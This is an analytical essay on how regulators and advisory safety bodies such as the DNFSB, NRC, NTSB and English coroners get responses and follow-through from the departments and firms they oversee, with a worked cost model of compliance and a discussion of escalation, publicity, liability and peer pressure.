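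The dispute has since reopened. The Board's January 2026 report listed no formal refusals but did list long delays. In one case, the Board's staff had tried for five months to talk to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons sites, about fire protection at an underground laboratory for nuclear weapons experiments. During that time, before the Board could comment, NNSA's leaders conditionally approved an exemption from fire safety requirements, although their own experts had found the exemption technically unjustified.

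On 10 March 2026 two senior DOE officials sent the department's field managers a memorandum telling staff not to give the Board draft standards or deliberative information. If staff thought a request might exceed the Board's authority, they were to refer it upwards and supply nothing in the meantime. The officials argued that the Board is an advisory body whose authority covers only standards now in force at defence nuclear facilities and excludes the safety of atomic weapons. They also argued that the department has to protect the confidential deliberations of the President and the Secretary.

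The DNFSB (2026) answered in a letter to the Secretary on 29 April, pointing out that Congress had promised the access that "the Board considers necessary", and that the clause excluding weapons safety also gives the Board any weapons information it needs for its other work. On draft standards the Board seems to have the better argument, since Congress would hardly have forbidden it to publish deliberative information it was never meant to receive. GAO reached a similar view in 2020. DOE's argument about jurisdiction is stronger, because its sites do contain buildings that the law does not cover. But NNSA staff now black out whatever they consider irrelevant in reports from the Nevada site, so the organisation under review decides what the reviewer sees.

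On 10 July the DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit refusals in six months and called its difficulties with access the most significant in its history. For example, NNSA had refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety requirements at Pantex. The Board also had to abandon, at least temporarily, a review of the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current. When DOE had not answered long-overdue requests, the Board counted them as "constructively denied", which put DOE's silence on the record. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on 23 November that access to the Nevada site was still restricted.

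### A board with one member

The Board's management has improved. In 2018 outside reviewers blamed a divided Board for poor morale and weak performance. GAO found in September 2025 that the Board had fully addressed 36 of the 41 management recommendations from GAO, the NRC's inspector general and the National Academy of Public Administration. The Board's score for staff engagement and satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024. GAO's remaining criticism was that the Board's staffing plan lacked assigned responsibilities and deadlines.

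Vacancies are a harder problem for the Board, which has not had five members since 2017. It lacked its quorum of three from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost it again in January 2025. The term of one of the two remaining members ended that October. Patricia Lee was the only member in July 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The two members GAO interviewed each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A five-year term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is vacant, so the newest member joined nearly two years into the term. In the same 2019 act that widened the Board's access, Congress stopped members from staying on after their terms except to preserve a quorum. Officials told GAO that the aim was to remove members who did not work well with others.

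According to GAO, after a year without a quorum the Board can essentially offer only non-binding advice. By that reckoning, the year ended in January 2026. The Board's recommendations never bound the Secretary to act, so it loses the power to issue them and start the section 2286d timetable. The President, who heads the executive branch, including DOE, also nominates the Board's members and can therefore suspend much of the duty to respond by leaving seats empty.

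In 2025 DOE officials told GAO that the state of the Board's membership did not affect their day-to-day dealings with it. By April 2026, according to the Board, some career DOE officials were citing its lack of a quorum to explain why the department had not answered certain requests. The Board replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

### Two lighter duties

The Secretary of Transportation must answer an NTSB recommendation within 90 days, but has lighter duties after that first reply. The Secretary does not have to reconsider a recommendation after refusing it, and the law sets no general deadline for finishing work that the Secretary has accepted.

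In England and Wales, a coroner who investigates a death and finds a risk of further deaths must send a prevention of future deaths report to someone who may be able to act on the concern. The recipient may be a hospital, a government department or a private company, and has 56 days to reply in writing. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes no action. The coroner sends the report and the reply to the Chief Coroner, who may publish them. The coroner cannot punish a recipient for rejecting the concern.

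| | DNFSB | NTSB | Coroner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must reply | Secretary of Energy | Secretary of Transportation | Whoever receives the report, including private firms |
| Time to reply | 45 days from publication, or up to 90 with an extension | 90 days | 56 days, unless the coroner allows longer |
| After acceptance | A plan, which the Secretary must complete | A proposed timetable | A description of the action and a timetable |
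| After refusal | A second decision, with reasons sent to Congress | Detailed reasons | An explanation |

Of the three, the coroners' duty is the closest legal model for a duty on firms, because it binds private recipients directly. It also differs in that the coroner normally raises a concern and leaves the remedy to the recipient, who can't just write "accepted" and has to say what it will do. But outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the action deals with the concern, since the coroner hasn't said what would be enough.

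A lighter duty is also easier to use often. The DNFSB's full procedure requires a draft, findings, supporting data and a risk assessment for every recommendation, which may partly explain why it sends many more letters than recommendations. A coroner can write a short report after an inquest and get an answer within two months.

### What makes a reply informative

Outsiders learn more from a reply if a named person with authority made the decision. Granholm signed the final decision on 2020-1, so members of Congress knew whom to question about it. When NNSA refused to let the Board observe meetings about experiments in Nevada, it attributed the decision only to an "internal review". The Board had already asked the Secretary to confirm or reverse the earlier refusals by 30 May 2026, and he did not answer. The Board therefore could not tell whether the refusals were settled policy or one office's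 caution.

The reasons should be specific enough for someone to contest. DOE's objection that the Board lacked data on hazard categories was unwelcome but useful, because the Board could collect the data. In May 2026 NNSA's Nevada office told the Board only that a meeting about infrastructure there was "not appropriate for DNFSB attendance" under current guidance, which gave the Board little to rebut. Two weeks later NNSA added that such meetings were pre-decisional and mostly covered buildings outside the Board's remit, and the Board could contest both claims.

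Completion dates matter most when the recipient agrees. Granholm's acceptance gave none for its thirteen items, so nobody could have used it to show that DOE was late. The implementation plan did give dates, so the Board could tell Congress in 2026 which three documents were missing and for how long. This seems a good reason to ask for dates in the first reply.

Because DOE's reply is published, a worker at Pantex or a senator's aide can compare what DOE promised with what it did. The Board cannot issue orders, so it depends on such people to press DOE. Some details about weapons sites must stay secret, but the law still lets the public see whether the Secretary accepted a recommendation and, in general terms, why.

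Unlike the duties to respond to the NTSB and to coroners, DOE's duty to respond to the Board includes a second round after a refusal. The recipient has to defend its first answer to someone who has read it closely, and the commenter has to think again, as the Board did when it dropped part of 2020-1. But nearly 19 months passed between that recommendation and the final decision, and DOE finished the disputed regulation in the meantime. A deadline for the Board's reply would have saved some of that time. Congress could also have required DOE to delay the change until it had given its final answer, though that would be a binding rule, if only a temporary one.

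## Checking that promised action is taken

A reactor company that agrees to an NRC request normally makes a regulatory commitment. Unlike the Secretary of Energy's implementation plan, this commitment is not legally binding. The company keeps the list of its commitments and can change many of them without permission. The NRC audits a sample of them every three years.

### What counts as a commitment

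Most US reactor companies manage their promises under *Guidelines for Managing NRC Commitment Changes* (NEI 99-04, 1999), a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation. The guide defines a commitment as "an explicit statement to take a specific action" that the company has agreed to or volunteered, and has submitted in writing on the docket, the NRC's official file for the plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011) gives examples. One company promised to keep at least 25,000 gallons of usable fuel oil for each emergency diesel generator while the NRC held off enforcing a requirement. Another promised new sump screens at two reactors in response to a generic letter about the sumps that collect water after a pipe break.

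The definition leaves out much of what companies tell the NRC. Suppose a valve fails a test, putting the plant in breach of its licence, and the company writes that it will replace the valve's motor and comply by 1 June. Under NEI 99-04, the commitment is normally only the promise to comply by 1 June. The company can repair the valve some other way, although the guide advises it to tell the NRC about significant changes of plan.

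The institute also advises companies to let only designated people make commitments, and to warn the NRC that a spoken promise does not count until one of those people puts it in writing. It advises companies to check the NRC's letters and inspection reports for promises they never made and correct any they find. It also suggests they consider adding a sunset clause, which sets a period for judging whether the promised action works. These practices protect companies from accidental promises and give the regulator a clearer record.

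### Changing a promise

Under NEI 99-04, a company that wants to change or drop a commitment works through five questions. NRC (2013), an instruction to the agency's reactor staff known as LIC-105, summarises them.

| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does a regulation already control changes to it, for example because it is in the plant's final safety analysis report? | Follow that regulation, which may require the NRC's approval first |
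| Could the change stop safety equipment from doing its job, and does it involve a significant hazard? | Tell the NRC before making the change; the NRC decides whether its approval is needed |
| Did the company make the promise to get back into compliance with an obligation? | If the compliance date is moving, tell the NRC before the original date |
| Did the NRC rely on the promise in making a decision? | Tell the NRC |
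| Is the promise still needed to stop a fault from recurring? | Report the change in a periodic summary |

If every answer is no, the company can make the change without telling the NRC. For example, a company that promised monthly checks on a pump and later replaced the pump with a better model could probably stop the checks this way.

No regulation requires most of these reports. A company can also use a different procedure without facing enforcement for it, though NRC auditors will note the difference. When a report arrives, the NRC's project manager for the plant briefly assesses it and calls in technical staff if it raises safety concerns. The NRC may respond with only a phone call and a note to the file.

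The institute had a reasonable case for this flexibility. Companies had sometimes kept outdated commitments because they feared the NRC would react badly to a change or because they found the process burdensome. But the guide encourages companies to review their costliest commitments and look for the cheapest adequate way to address the original problem, so the company that pays for a commitment is also the first to judge whether a cheaper alternative is safe enough. The fourth question is also hard for a company to answer, since it depends on what NRC staff were thinking when they approved something, perhaps many years earlier.

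### Why a safety finding cannot rest on a commitment

When the NRC approves a change to a plant's licence, its staff write a safety evaluation explaining why the plant will still be safe. Under LIC-105, they should not base any part of the approval on a commitment, because the company isn't legally bound to keep it. If they need the promised action to find the plant safe, they must make it an obligation, such as a licence condition, or put it in a mandated document, such as the final safety analysis report. An obligation is warranted if the action is essential to public health and safety; otherwise a commitment is enough.

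The wording of an approval can make it unclear whether a promised action is legally binding. In April 2012, NRC staff allowed the Farley and Braidwood plants to depart from a requirement, "subject to" the companies evaluating any flaws found in upcoming inspections. The staff had asked the companies to promise those evaluations as commitments. NRC officials later agreed that "subject to" had made the evaluations legally binding, but that calling them commitments could cause confusion. When the staff granted the same request from the Beaver Valley plant that July, they stated that the evaluation was an obligation, which the company could not change under its own commitment programme.

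Similarly, when a plant renews its licence, many of the commitments the company makes during the review end up in the safety analysis report or in licence conditions, and regional inspectors check that the work is complete. NRC documents have often continued to refer to these items as commitments, so LIC-105 warns project managers to check which procedure governs a change before accepting it.

### The three-year audits

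The NRC began requiring audits of companies' commitment programmes in 2003. Under the 2013 instruction, a project manager picks at least 10 commitments from the previous three years, including some still open, some completed and some changed or dropped. An audit takes about 60 hours, including travel, and the NRC bills the company for the time.

The project manager reads work orders, revised procedures, drawings and training plans, and may inspect equipment in person. They check whether the company promised to do something or only to start it. For example, a company that promised only to submit a request to revise a procedure can keep that promise without the procedure changing. The project manager also checks whether staff who later rewrite the procedure will be able to tell that part of it fulfils a promise to the NRC.

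If the audit finds a discrepancy, the company enters it in its own system for correcting faults. The NRC can send a notice of deviation for a broken commitment, or issue an order if it finds a regulatory deficiency. The project manager should write a report within 90 days of the visit, and the NRC makes it public.

### The 2011 audit of the auditors

The inspector general's office examined this system between October 2010 and May 2011. It read all 88 commitment audit reports that the NRC had published between January 2004 and February 2009, interviewed 54 NRC staff, spoke to industry and public interest representatives, and watched three audits.

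Project managers used different methods to find the commitments they were supposed to sample. Of the 20 the office asked, 40 per cent searched only the NRC's document library, 20 per cent used their own lists, and the rest combined the library with their own list or the company's. About half of the project managers interviewed said they would not physically check that the work was done, though every branch chief interviewed thought they should. In one audit, the project manager missed a whole year of commitments and saw no need to add them, because the company did its own internal audits.

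Many people also misunderstood what a commitment was. Of 33 people from the NRC, industry and public interest groups, 24 per cent thought the NRC could enforce one. Of 30 NRC staff, 27 per cent thought the NRC could base a regulatory decision on one. Some staff distinguished "big C" from "small c" commitments but defined them in contradictory ways. Seven of them described a commitment as a gentleman's agreement or as icing on the cake.

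These misunderstandings had affected approvals. The office found three cases in which staff had treated a commitment as important to safety or necessary for an approval.

- The NRC approved a change to the calibration of power monitoring equipment, and its approval letter stated that the decision was based on the company's commitment.
- A company promised to run its reactor at a lower power than its licence allowed. NRC staff said that breaking the promise could have harmed safe operation, and an agency lawyer confirmed that the NRC should have amended the licence instead.
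- Two NRC staff members said that a promise to modify a circuit breaker was necessary before the agency could let a plant keep its diesel generators out of service for longer.

The office had not searched for such cases systematically, so there may have been others. NRC managers had seen no need to track commitments, partly because they assumed staff did not rely on them.

The NRC did not keep its own list of companies' commitments. In 2007 an inspection found that a company had still not carried out a safety-significant commitment from 1979, and the NRC sent it a notice of deviation. Staff told the auditors that the agency had sent no notice for a broken commitment since then. Companies may have kept their promises well over those years, but the audits were so uneven that the absence of notices is weak evidence of this.

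Lochbaum (2011), in *NRC Doesn't Know the Meaning of Commitment*, argued that a company would be foolish to give the NRC a list that included promises it was breaking. A critic of the agency writing on the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog, he cited the Davis-Besse plant's promises in 1988 and 1999 to control corrosion from boric acid. His point applies to any system in which the regulator relies on firms to list their own promises.

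### How the recommendations were closed

The inspector general's office recommended clearer instructions on choosing a sample, clearer expectations for the audits, and training for all staff who review commitments. It also asked the NRC to find out how often staff had relied on commitments they should have made binding and, depending on the answer, to build a tool for tracking them.

The NRC rewrote LIC-105 in 2012 to include a list of sources to search and a requirement to look for misapplied commitments in recent safety evaluations. In 2013 it introduced an online course, which project managers would have to repeat every two years. It did not build a general tracking database. Eric Leeds, who headed the NRC's reactor office, gave the staff's reasons in *Status of Recommendations* (2013). Fourteen audits from April to December 2012 had found no misapplied commitments. A later audit at the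 Limerick plant found six misapplied commitments that staff had relied on when approving an increase in power and other changes, but the company had carried out all of them. The staff concluded that misapplied commitments were not widespread.

Leeds also argued that a database would be impractical because one plant, Grand Gulf, was tracking about 5,300 regulatory commitments. But only 77 of those were open action items, and the inspector general had asked for a tool to track only commitments that were important to safety or necessary for an approval. Staff and companies had also estimated to the auditors that each plant made three to ten new commitments a year. At ten a year, a plant would take about 530 years to reach 5,300, so the two figures presumably covered different things.

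The staff also argued that safety evaluations often do not mention the company's commitments, so there is no documented legal reliance on them. But a reviewer can rely on a promise without writing it down, and that kind of reliance is the hardest for a later auditor to find.

The staff did agree to open a tracking code for any misapplied commitment that needed further work after an audit. Stephen Dingbaum, the assistant inspector general for audits, accepted this in *Status of Recommendations* (Dingbaum, 2013) as meeting the intent of the recommendation, and by 25 November 2013 the office had closed all five recommendations. He had checked that the new instruction and the course existed, but the memorandum contains no evidence on whether staff understood commitments better than in 2011.

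These procedures may have changed since. NRC's *Fee Exemption Request for Review and Endorsement of NEI 99-04, Rev. 1* (2023) concerned a revised version of the industry guide, and a May 2025 executive order directed what Power Magazine calls a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance.

### Hardened vents

The longest test of voluntary action in US reactor safety concerns the Mark I containment, a fairly small vessel around some boiling water reactors, connected to a pool that condenses steam. If a plant can't remove heat from the reactor for a long time, pressure builds up in the containment and operators may have to vent it. In the 1980s, emergency procedures at these plants already told operators to vent in some circumstances, but the existing vent path could not withstand the pressure, and using it might have cut off access to vital parts of the plant.

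In the NRC's *Installation of a Hardened Wetwell Vent* (Generic Letter 89-16, 1989), staff strongly encouraged companies to install a stronger vent. They estimated that it would reduce the likelihood of a core melt from a long-term loss of heat removal by about a factor of 10. Companies had 45 days to send either a schedule for installing the vent or an estimate of its cost. If a company declined to install one, the NRC would analyse whether the benefit justified ordering it to. If the company sent no cost estimate either, the staff would assume $750,000, so withholding an estimate could not delay the analysis.

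Companies then installed hardened vents at nearly all the Mark I plants. This was a success for a non-binding request, but the threat of an order probably contributed. Companies could do the work under a regulation that lets them make certain changes without prior approval, so the NRC did not review most of the designs in detail.

The request also did not ask companies to build a vent that worked without alternating-current power, though the staff had asked what it would cost to make one do so. During the Fukushima accident in 2011, operators without power could not open similar vents from the control room. An American company could have kept its promise in full and still had a vent that was hard to use in a long blackout. A binding rule in 1989 might have had the same gap, but inspectors would have had a standard to check against and the NRC would have had a text to amend. In a vote on the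 post-Fukushima orders (NRC, 2012), a commissioner noted that the agency had never updated its regulations to reflect what it had learned about vents from the 1989 letter.

### What the NRC ordered after Fukushima and what it left voluntary

In the 1990s the industry also adopted severe accident management guidelines, which set out what plant staff should do once the reactor's fuel has started to melt. Every US plant had them by the end of 1998, under a voluntary industry initiative that the NRC did not routinely inspect.

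In the spring of 2011 NRC inspectors checked the guidelines at every plant. All the plants had them, but some had not kept them up to date or included them in regular drills. The NRC's post-accident task force reported that the inspectors attributed this inconsistency to the guidelines being voluntary. The inspectors also checked emergency equipment that the NRC had made compulsory after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and found that some pumps failed when tested and some equipment was missing. The legal requirement had not guaranteed good maintenance, but it did let inspectors cite a violation.

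The Commission then had to decide which measures to make binding.

| Measure | Status before the accident | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Portable pumps and power supplies for a long blackout | Partly covered by the post-2001 requirements | Ordered in March 2012 |
| Reliable water-level instruments in spent fuel pools | Not required to the new standard | Ordered in March 2012 |
| Hardened vents | Voluntary at Mark I plants | Ordered in March 2012 for Mark I and the similar Mark II plants; stricter order in June 2013 |
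| Filters on the vents | Not required | Not required; the Commission ended work on a possible rule in August 2015 |
| Severe accident guidelines | Voluntary | Left voluntary in August 2015 |

The first vent order applied to 31 reactors (Power Magazine, *NRC Orders Venting Systems Improvements, Probes Foreign Ownership*). The 2013 order required vents that could handle the pressure, heat, hydrogen and radiation from a damaged reactor. Staff had also put forward filtered vents and a broader strategy for confining radioactive material, but the Commission chose the upgraded vents (Federal Register, 2013).

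NRC staff had proposed a binding requirement on the severe accident guidelines as part of a wider rule. The Commission removed it because the majority did not think the expected safety benefit met the test in the backfit rule. Companies instead gave the NRC written commitments to keep the guidelines up to date, and the agency now checks the guidelines regularly in its inspections, which dealt with part of the 2011 problem. But if a company lets the guidelines lapse, the NRC can still cite only a broken promise, unless it can show that the company breached some other requirement.

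### Public tracking by the NTSB

The NTSB keeps its own record of what the recipients of its recommendations have promised. It gives each recommendation a status, which it publishes and updates as replies arrive. The main status categories are listed below.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, Await Response | The recipient has not yet replied |
| Open, Acceptable Response | The recipient plans action that would satisfy the recommendation once complete |
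| Open, Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans a different action that would meet the same aim |
| Open, Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or plans too little, and the Board is still trying to persuade it |
| Closed, Acceptable Action | The recipient has done what the Board recommended |
| Closed, Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has met the aim in another way |
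| Closed, Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient has done more than the Board recommended |
| Closed, Unacceptable Action | The recipient has not done enough, and the Board sees no point in pressing further |
| Closed, Reconsidered | The recipient has persuaded the Board that the recommendation was wrong or unnecessary |

Smaller categories cover recommendations that the Board has replaced or that no longer apply.

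The most useful distinction is between an acceptable plan and completed action. When an airline regulator promises new inspection rules in response to a recommendation from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the Board marks the recommendation "Open, Acceptable Response" and keeps it open until the rules exist. If the regulator abandons the rules, the Board can change the status to unacceptable, and anyone following the recommendation can see the change. By contrast, a reactor company that drops a commitment under NEI 99-04 may only have to note this in its own files.

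The categories also separate refusals that convinced the Board from refusals that did not, which an acceptance rate alone would count the same way. A regulator with many "Reconsidered" closures may be making poor recommendations, while one with many "Unacceptable Action" closures may be making good ones that recipients ignore.

The NTSB's system also has weaknesses. The Board has no inspectors who routinely visit recipients, so it judges most actions from the documents they send. The NRC's audits have faults, but they can send someone to inspect the equipment in person. A closed NTSB recommendation also doesn't show whether accidents became less likely, only that the recipient acted.

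Copying the NTSB's approach for every promise at every reactor would be hard, as Leeds argued about the database. But the NRC could publish each plant's status on every action it requests in a bulletin or generic letter, and leave minor promises to the companies. If it had done this for the 1989 letter, it would have had to decide what an acceptable vent was before closing any plant's entry.

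## Why a firm acts on a comment it may refuse

Nearly every US plant with a Mark I containment installed the hardened vent that the NRC requested in 1989, although the companies could lawfully have refused. A firm in that position weighs the drawbacks of following the regulator's suggestion against those of refusing. The drawbacks of refusing depend on how the regulator, the courts, customers and other firms are likely to react.

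### A model of the choice

The following model is an original illustration with invented figures. Suppose that following a comment would cost a firm *c*. If the firm refuses, it loses *r* through damage to its reputation and greater legal exposure. There is also a probability *q* that the regulator then issues an order. The order makes the firm pay *c* after all, plus a further loss *D* from penalties, lost production and legal fees. On average, refusing costs *r* + *q*(*c* + *D*). The firm accepts the comment if *c* is no larger than that, which is the same as saying that

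*c* ≤ (*r* + *qD*) / (1 − *q*)

With *D* at $50 million, the most the firm will spend is as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | *r* | *q* | Most the firm will spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code that few outsiders watch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Comment from a body with no reserve power | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Comment, order unlikely | 5 | 0.1 | About 11 |
| Comment, order as likely as not | 5 | 0.5 | 60 |
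| Binding rule with almost certain enforcement | 5 | 0.95 | 1,050 |

If a repair costs $20 million and the chance of an order, *q*, is one in ten, refusing costs 5 + 0.1 × 70, or $12 million, so the firm refuses. If the chance is one in two, refusing costs $40 million and the firm does the repair. The firm switches at a *q* of about 0.21. The highest repair cost at which the firm complies rises steeply with *q*, because a firm that is likely to be ordered to do the repair will probably pay for it anyway, so refusing saves it less. At *q* = 1 refusing saves nothing, and the firm complies whatever the repair costs.

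The model does not account for a comment changing the firm's estimate of how dangerous the hazard is. If the $20 million repair would also save the firm an expected $17 million in accident losses, its net cost is only $3 million, and the firm should do it even if no order can follow. The firm might not have noticed this without the letter. The model also covers only one comment, though most regulated firms will deal with the same regulator again. It allows only acceptance or refusal, though a firm can accept and then move slowly.

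The model also treats the firm as caring only about money. *The Benign Big Gun* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992), a chapter on how regulators secure compliance, draws on Braithwaite's interviews and observation in several industries. It reports that profit-making nursing homes often agreed to costly changes even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Managers explained that the law required the change or that the inspector was right about what was best for residents. Those inspectors were applying legal standards, so some of this may have been respect for law that a recommendation wouldn't attract. In *Safety is not proprietary*, the US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which examined the 2010 spill, likewise centred its advice on commitment to safety by a company's chief executive and board.

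### Escalation

A firm will discount an order that it doesn't expect the regulator to issue. Ayres and Braithwaite address this with the enforcement pyramid, a series of increasingly severe measures in which the regulator escalates only as far as it must. In their example, most enforcement happens at the base, where inspectors try persuasion. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, prosecutes, shuts the plant or suspends its licence, and finally revokes the licence. The NRC's range of documents, from information notices to orders, has a similar shape.

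The steps in the middle matter because a regulator with only one drastic sanction can rarely use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences. In the model, suppose a regulator can only revoke a licence, which would cost the firm $1 billion but has a one in a thousand chance of happening. With *r* still at 5, the most the firm will spend is about $6 million, hardly more than if the regulator had no power. If the regulator instead has a sanction worth $20 million and uses it against three refusers in ten, the limit rises to about $16 million.

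A drastic sanction can be credible if a regulator uses it often. The US health department bars roughly three to four thousand people and firms a year from federal healthcare programmes such as Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Hospitals have closed soon after losing access to these programmes. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) reports that a former senior official described the threat as hanging over every firm. Even so, the department has historically been reluctant to exclude hospitals because of the harm to others.

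The pyramid also reduces the gain from delay. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a firm may rationally hold out even when compliance is cheap, since negotiating at least postpones the cost and may reduce it. Holding out is less attractive if each refusal brings a heavier penalty or more frequent inspections. The regulator should also step back down the pyramid when the firm cooperates. This advice builds on John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated game in which the firm and the regulator both do better by cooperating, but each is tempted to exploit the other. He recommends that the regulator play tit for tat, cooperating at first, punishing a firm that cheats, and forgiving it once it complies.

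But a regulator can't simply raise *q* as high as possible. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator that mostly punishes insults managers who think of themselves as responsible, and encourages firms to share methods of legal resistance. In the model's terms, threats may raise *q* while weakening the firm's own wish to be safe.

The threat may also come from a legislature. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements that polluters join because legislation may otherwise follow. In Glachant's (2003) model, in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, lobbying on both sides determines the probability of that legislation. A firm that receives a comment can also lobby against an order, or fix the most visible part of a problem so that an order looks unnecessary. The firm's estimate of *q* also depends on the regulator's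 record, and regulators have sometimes not used a power they had, as at the Davis-Besse reactor.

### Approvals, examiners and compliance staff

Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied how firms treat the guidance in which US agencies explain how they expect to interpret the law or use their discretion. As with a comment, a firm can legally decline to follow it. Between September 2016 and July 2017 he interviewed 135 people in eight fields of regulation. About half worked in industry and a quarter in the agencies, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions. He found them through referrals from well-connected people, so they are not a random sample, and he relied on their reports of what firms do rather than measuring it. But their accounts explain why the pressure to follow guidance is strong in some fields and weak in others.

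The strongest pressure came from approvals. Carmakers can't ship a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies its exhaust emissions. A former senior EPA official told Parrillo that carmakers have to do whatever the certifying office says, partly because it can keep asking questions. A delay of a year or two is too short to sue over but long enough for a competitor to get ahead. Pulp and paper mills also need an EPA permit, which they must renew every five years, but a mill that applies on time can keep operating under the old permit until the new one arrives. Delay therefore hurts mills less than carmakers, so mills can push back much harder.

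Banks follow guidance partly because they will see the same officials again. Examiners from a federal agency typically visit every one to three years, and the biggest banks have examiners on site all year. The rules are so complicated that every bank will break some of them, so a bank wants its examiner to believe that its mistakes were honest. A former senior Federal Reserve official who had advised banks warned against telling an examiner that something "was only guidance". The agencies also support each other's demands. In one case, when a bank disagreed with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about the bureau's demands, another regulator refused to let the bank grow until it had settled. A body that can't issue orders may therefore have some influence on a firm if an agency whose approval the firm needs takes the body's comments seriously.

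Compliance staff add pressure from inside the firm. Interviewees described them as caring less than lawyers about whether a requirement was legally binding. Ayres and Braithwaite report similar internal pressure in coal mines and nursing homes, where managers sometimes took an inspector aside and said that head office had refused to pay for a safety improvement but would pay if the inspector insisted. A written comment presumably gives such a manager something to show head office, even if the firm could lawfully reject it.

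Most of these pressures are missing in workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, gives no advance approvals. It has so few inspectors that, in the states it covers directly, the average employer could expect a visit about once a century. Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Parrillo that fines were often $3,000 to $5,000. One former OSHA official said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all", though others thought that large companies took it seriously. OSHA's binding rules face the same problem, because inspections are so rare that a firm has little to fear from breaking them. In the model, a binding rule comes close to *q* = 1 only if it is enforced.

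### Publicity

Publishing a comment can raise *r*, but how much depends on who would be harmed. Parrillo reviews studies of how share prices react when investors learn that an agency is investigating or penalising a company. If the alleged misconduct hurt the company's own customers or investors, as with fraud or unsafe products, the price usually fell by more than the expected penalties and damages, and in accounting fraud cases by about seven times as much. If it hurt people who did no business with the company, as pollution usually does, the price fell by roughly the amount of the penalties and damages, so the bad publicity seems to have cost the company nothing extra.

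This is a problem for relying on publicity to prevent disasters, because the people near a reactor or a chemical plant are mostly not its customers. A reactor's customers may even prefer the cheaper electricity. The same might be true of a frontier AI developer whose model endangered people who weren't its customers. Another limit is that the studies looked at enforcement, which is worse news for a firm than a published comment.

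Concern for reputation can also lead a firm to act. Ayres and Braithwaite describe interviews that Braithwaite and Brent Fisse conducted with executives of large companies that had been through public scandals. Few reported serious financial damage, but they cared deeply about the publicity and regarded their own and their company's reputation as priceless. Local reputation can matter too, since a chemical company needs its neighbours' goodwill when it applies to expand a plant. This motive is probably weaker for smaller firms with no brand to protect.

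### Liability, insurance and loans

A written comment can increase a firm's legal risk if it does nothing. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Suppose a regulator writes to a chemical company that a relief valve is likely to stick, the company declines to replace it, and the valve sticks and injures a worker. The company can still argue that its decision was reasonable, and good reasons in its reply would help, but it will struggle to claim that the failure was unforeseeable. Lawyers whom Parrillo interviewed about healthcare said that ignoring guidance can also count as evidence of intent in criminal cases.

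Lawsuits also follow some official warnings. Three interviewees told Parrillo that a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could prompt claims by state attorneys general or groups of consumers. A former senior FDA lawyer thought these claims hurt small food companies but that large ones could cope with them. Parrillo found little data on how strongly such claims affect companies' behaviour. Between 2008 and 2015, state attorneys general collected $3.5 billion in penalties from drug companies, less than a sixth of what the federal government imposed.

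Liability puts limited pressure on a company because it depends on an accident happening and on someone proving the cause. It also deters the largest disasters least, since a company can't pay out more than it is worth. A company that fears lawsuits may also send guarded replies, because a frank admission could be used in court. A duty to respond can partly offset this by making silence a breach, but it can't ensure that a reply is candid.

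Insurers and lenders have money at stake, so they could pass some of this risk back to the firm before an accident. An insurer that reads an unanswered comment might raise the premium, refuse to cover the hazard or require the repair as a condition of cover. A bank might ask about open comments before making a loan. Both need access to the comment, though, and they may have little reason to act if their own losses would be small, as when the policy has a low limit or the loan has good security. The size of the effect is uncertain. In a rough parallel from Medicare, a former official said that healthcare providers searched hard for the latest guidance mainly because they feared not getting paid.

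### Peer pressure in the nuclear industry

US nuclear companies also receive comments from one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards and evaluates plants. *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, an article on the trade site Reliabilityweb, describes INPO's annual conference for the companies' senior executives. In a closed session, the chief executives see a ranking of performers from best to worst. An executive whose company ranks near the bottom has to sit among peers who know the business and may suffer for that company's mistakes.

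An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public and politicians against all of them, so each company has a stake in how the others run their reactors. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from this shared risk. It treats the transformation of the industry's safety standards and management after Three Mile Island as a surprising success for self-regulation. In the model, INPO increases *r* without publishing anything. A chief executive may mind a bad ranking in front of forty peers more than a critical letter in a public file.

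INPO, however, had the backing of the NRC, which could shut a plant throughout this period, and it is hard to tell from the history of one industry how much of the improvement came from each. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill proposed a similar body for oil and gas. Morse, in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary of the commission's report written for the British rail industry, stresses that such self-policing should be a "supplement" to government regulation. Companies also depend less on one another's safety in industries where the public doesn't blame all of them for one company's accident, or where a rival's disaster brings in new customers.

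### When advice works like law

Critics of non-binding guidance object that this pressure lets an agency impose requirements without following the procedure for making rules. A US agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it issues a binding regulation, but it can issue guidance without doing so. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* that agencies can bind firms this way without adequate notice or public input.

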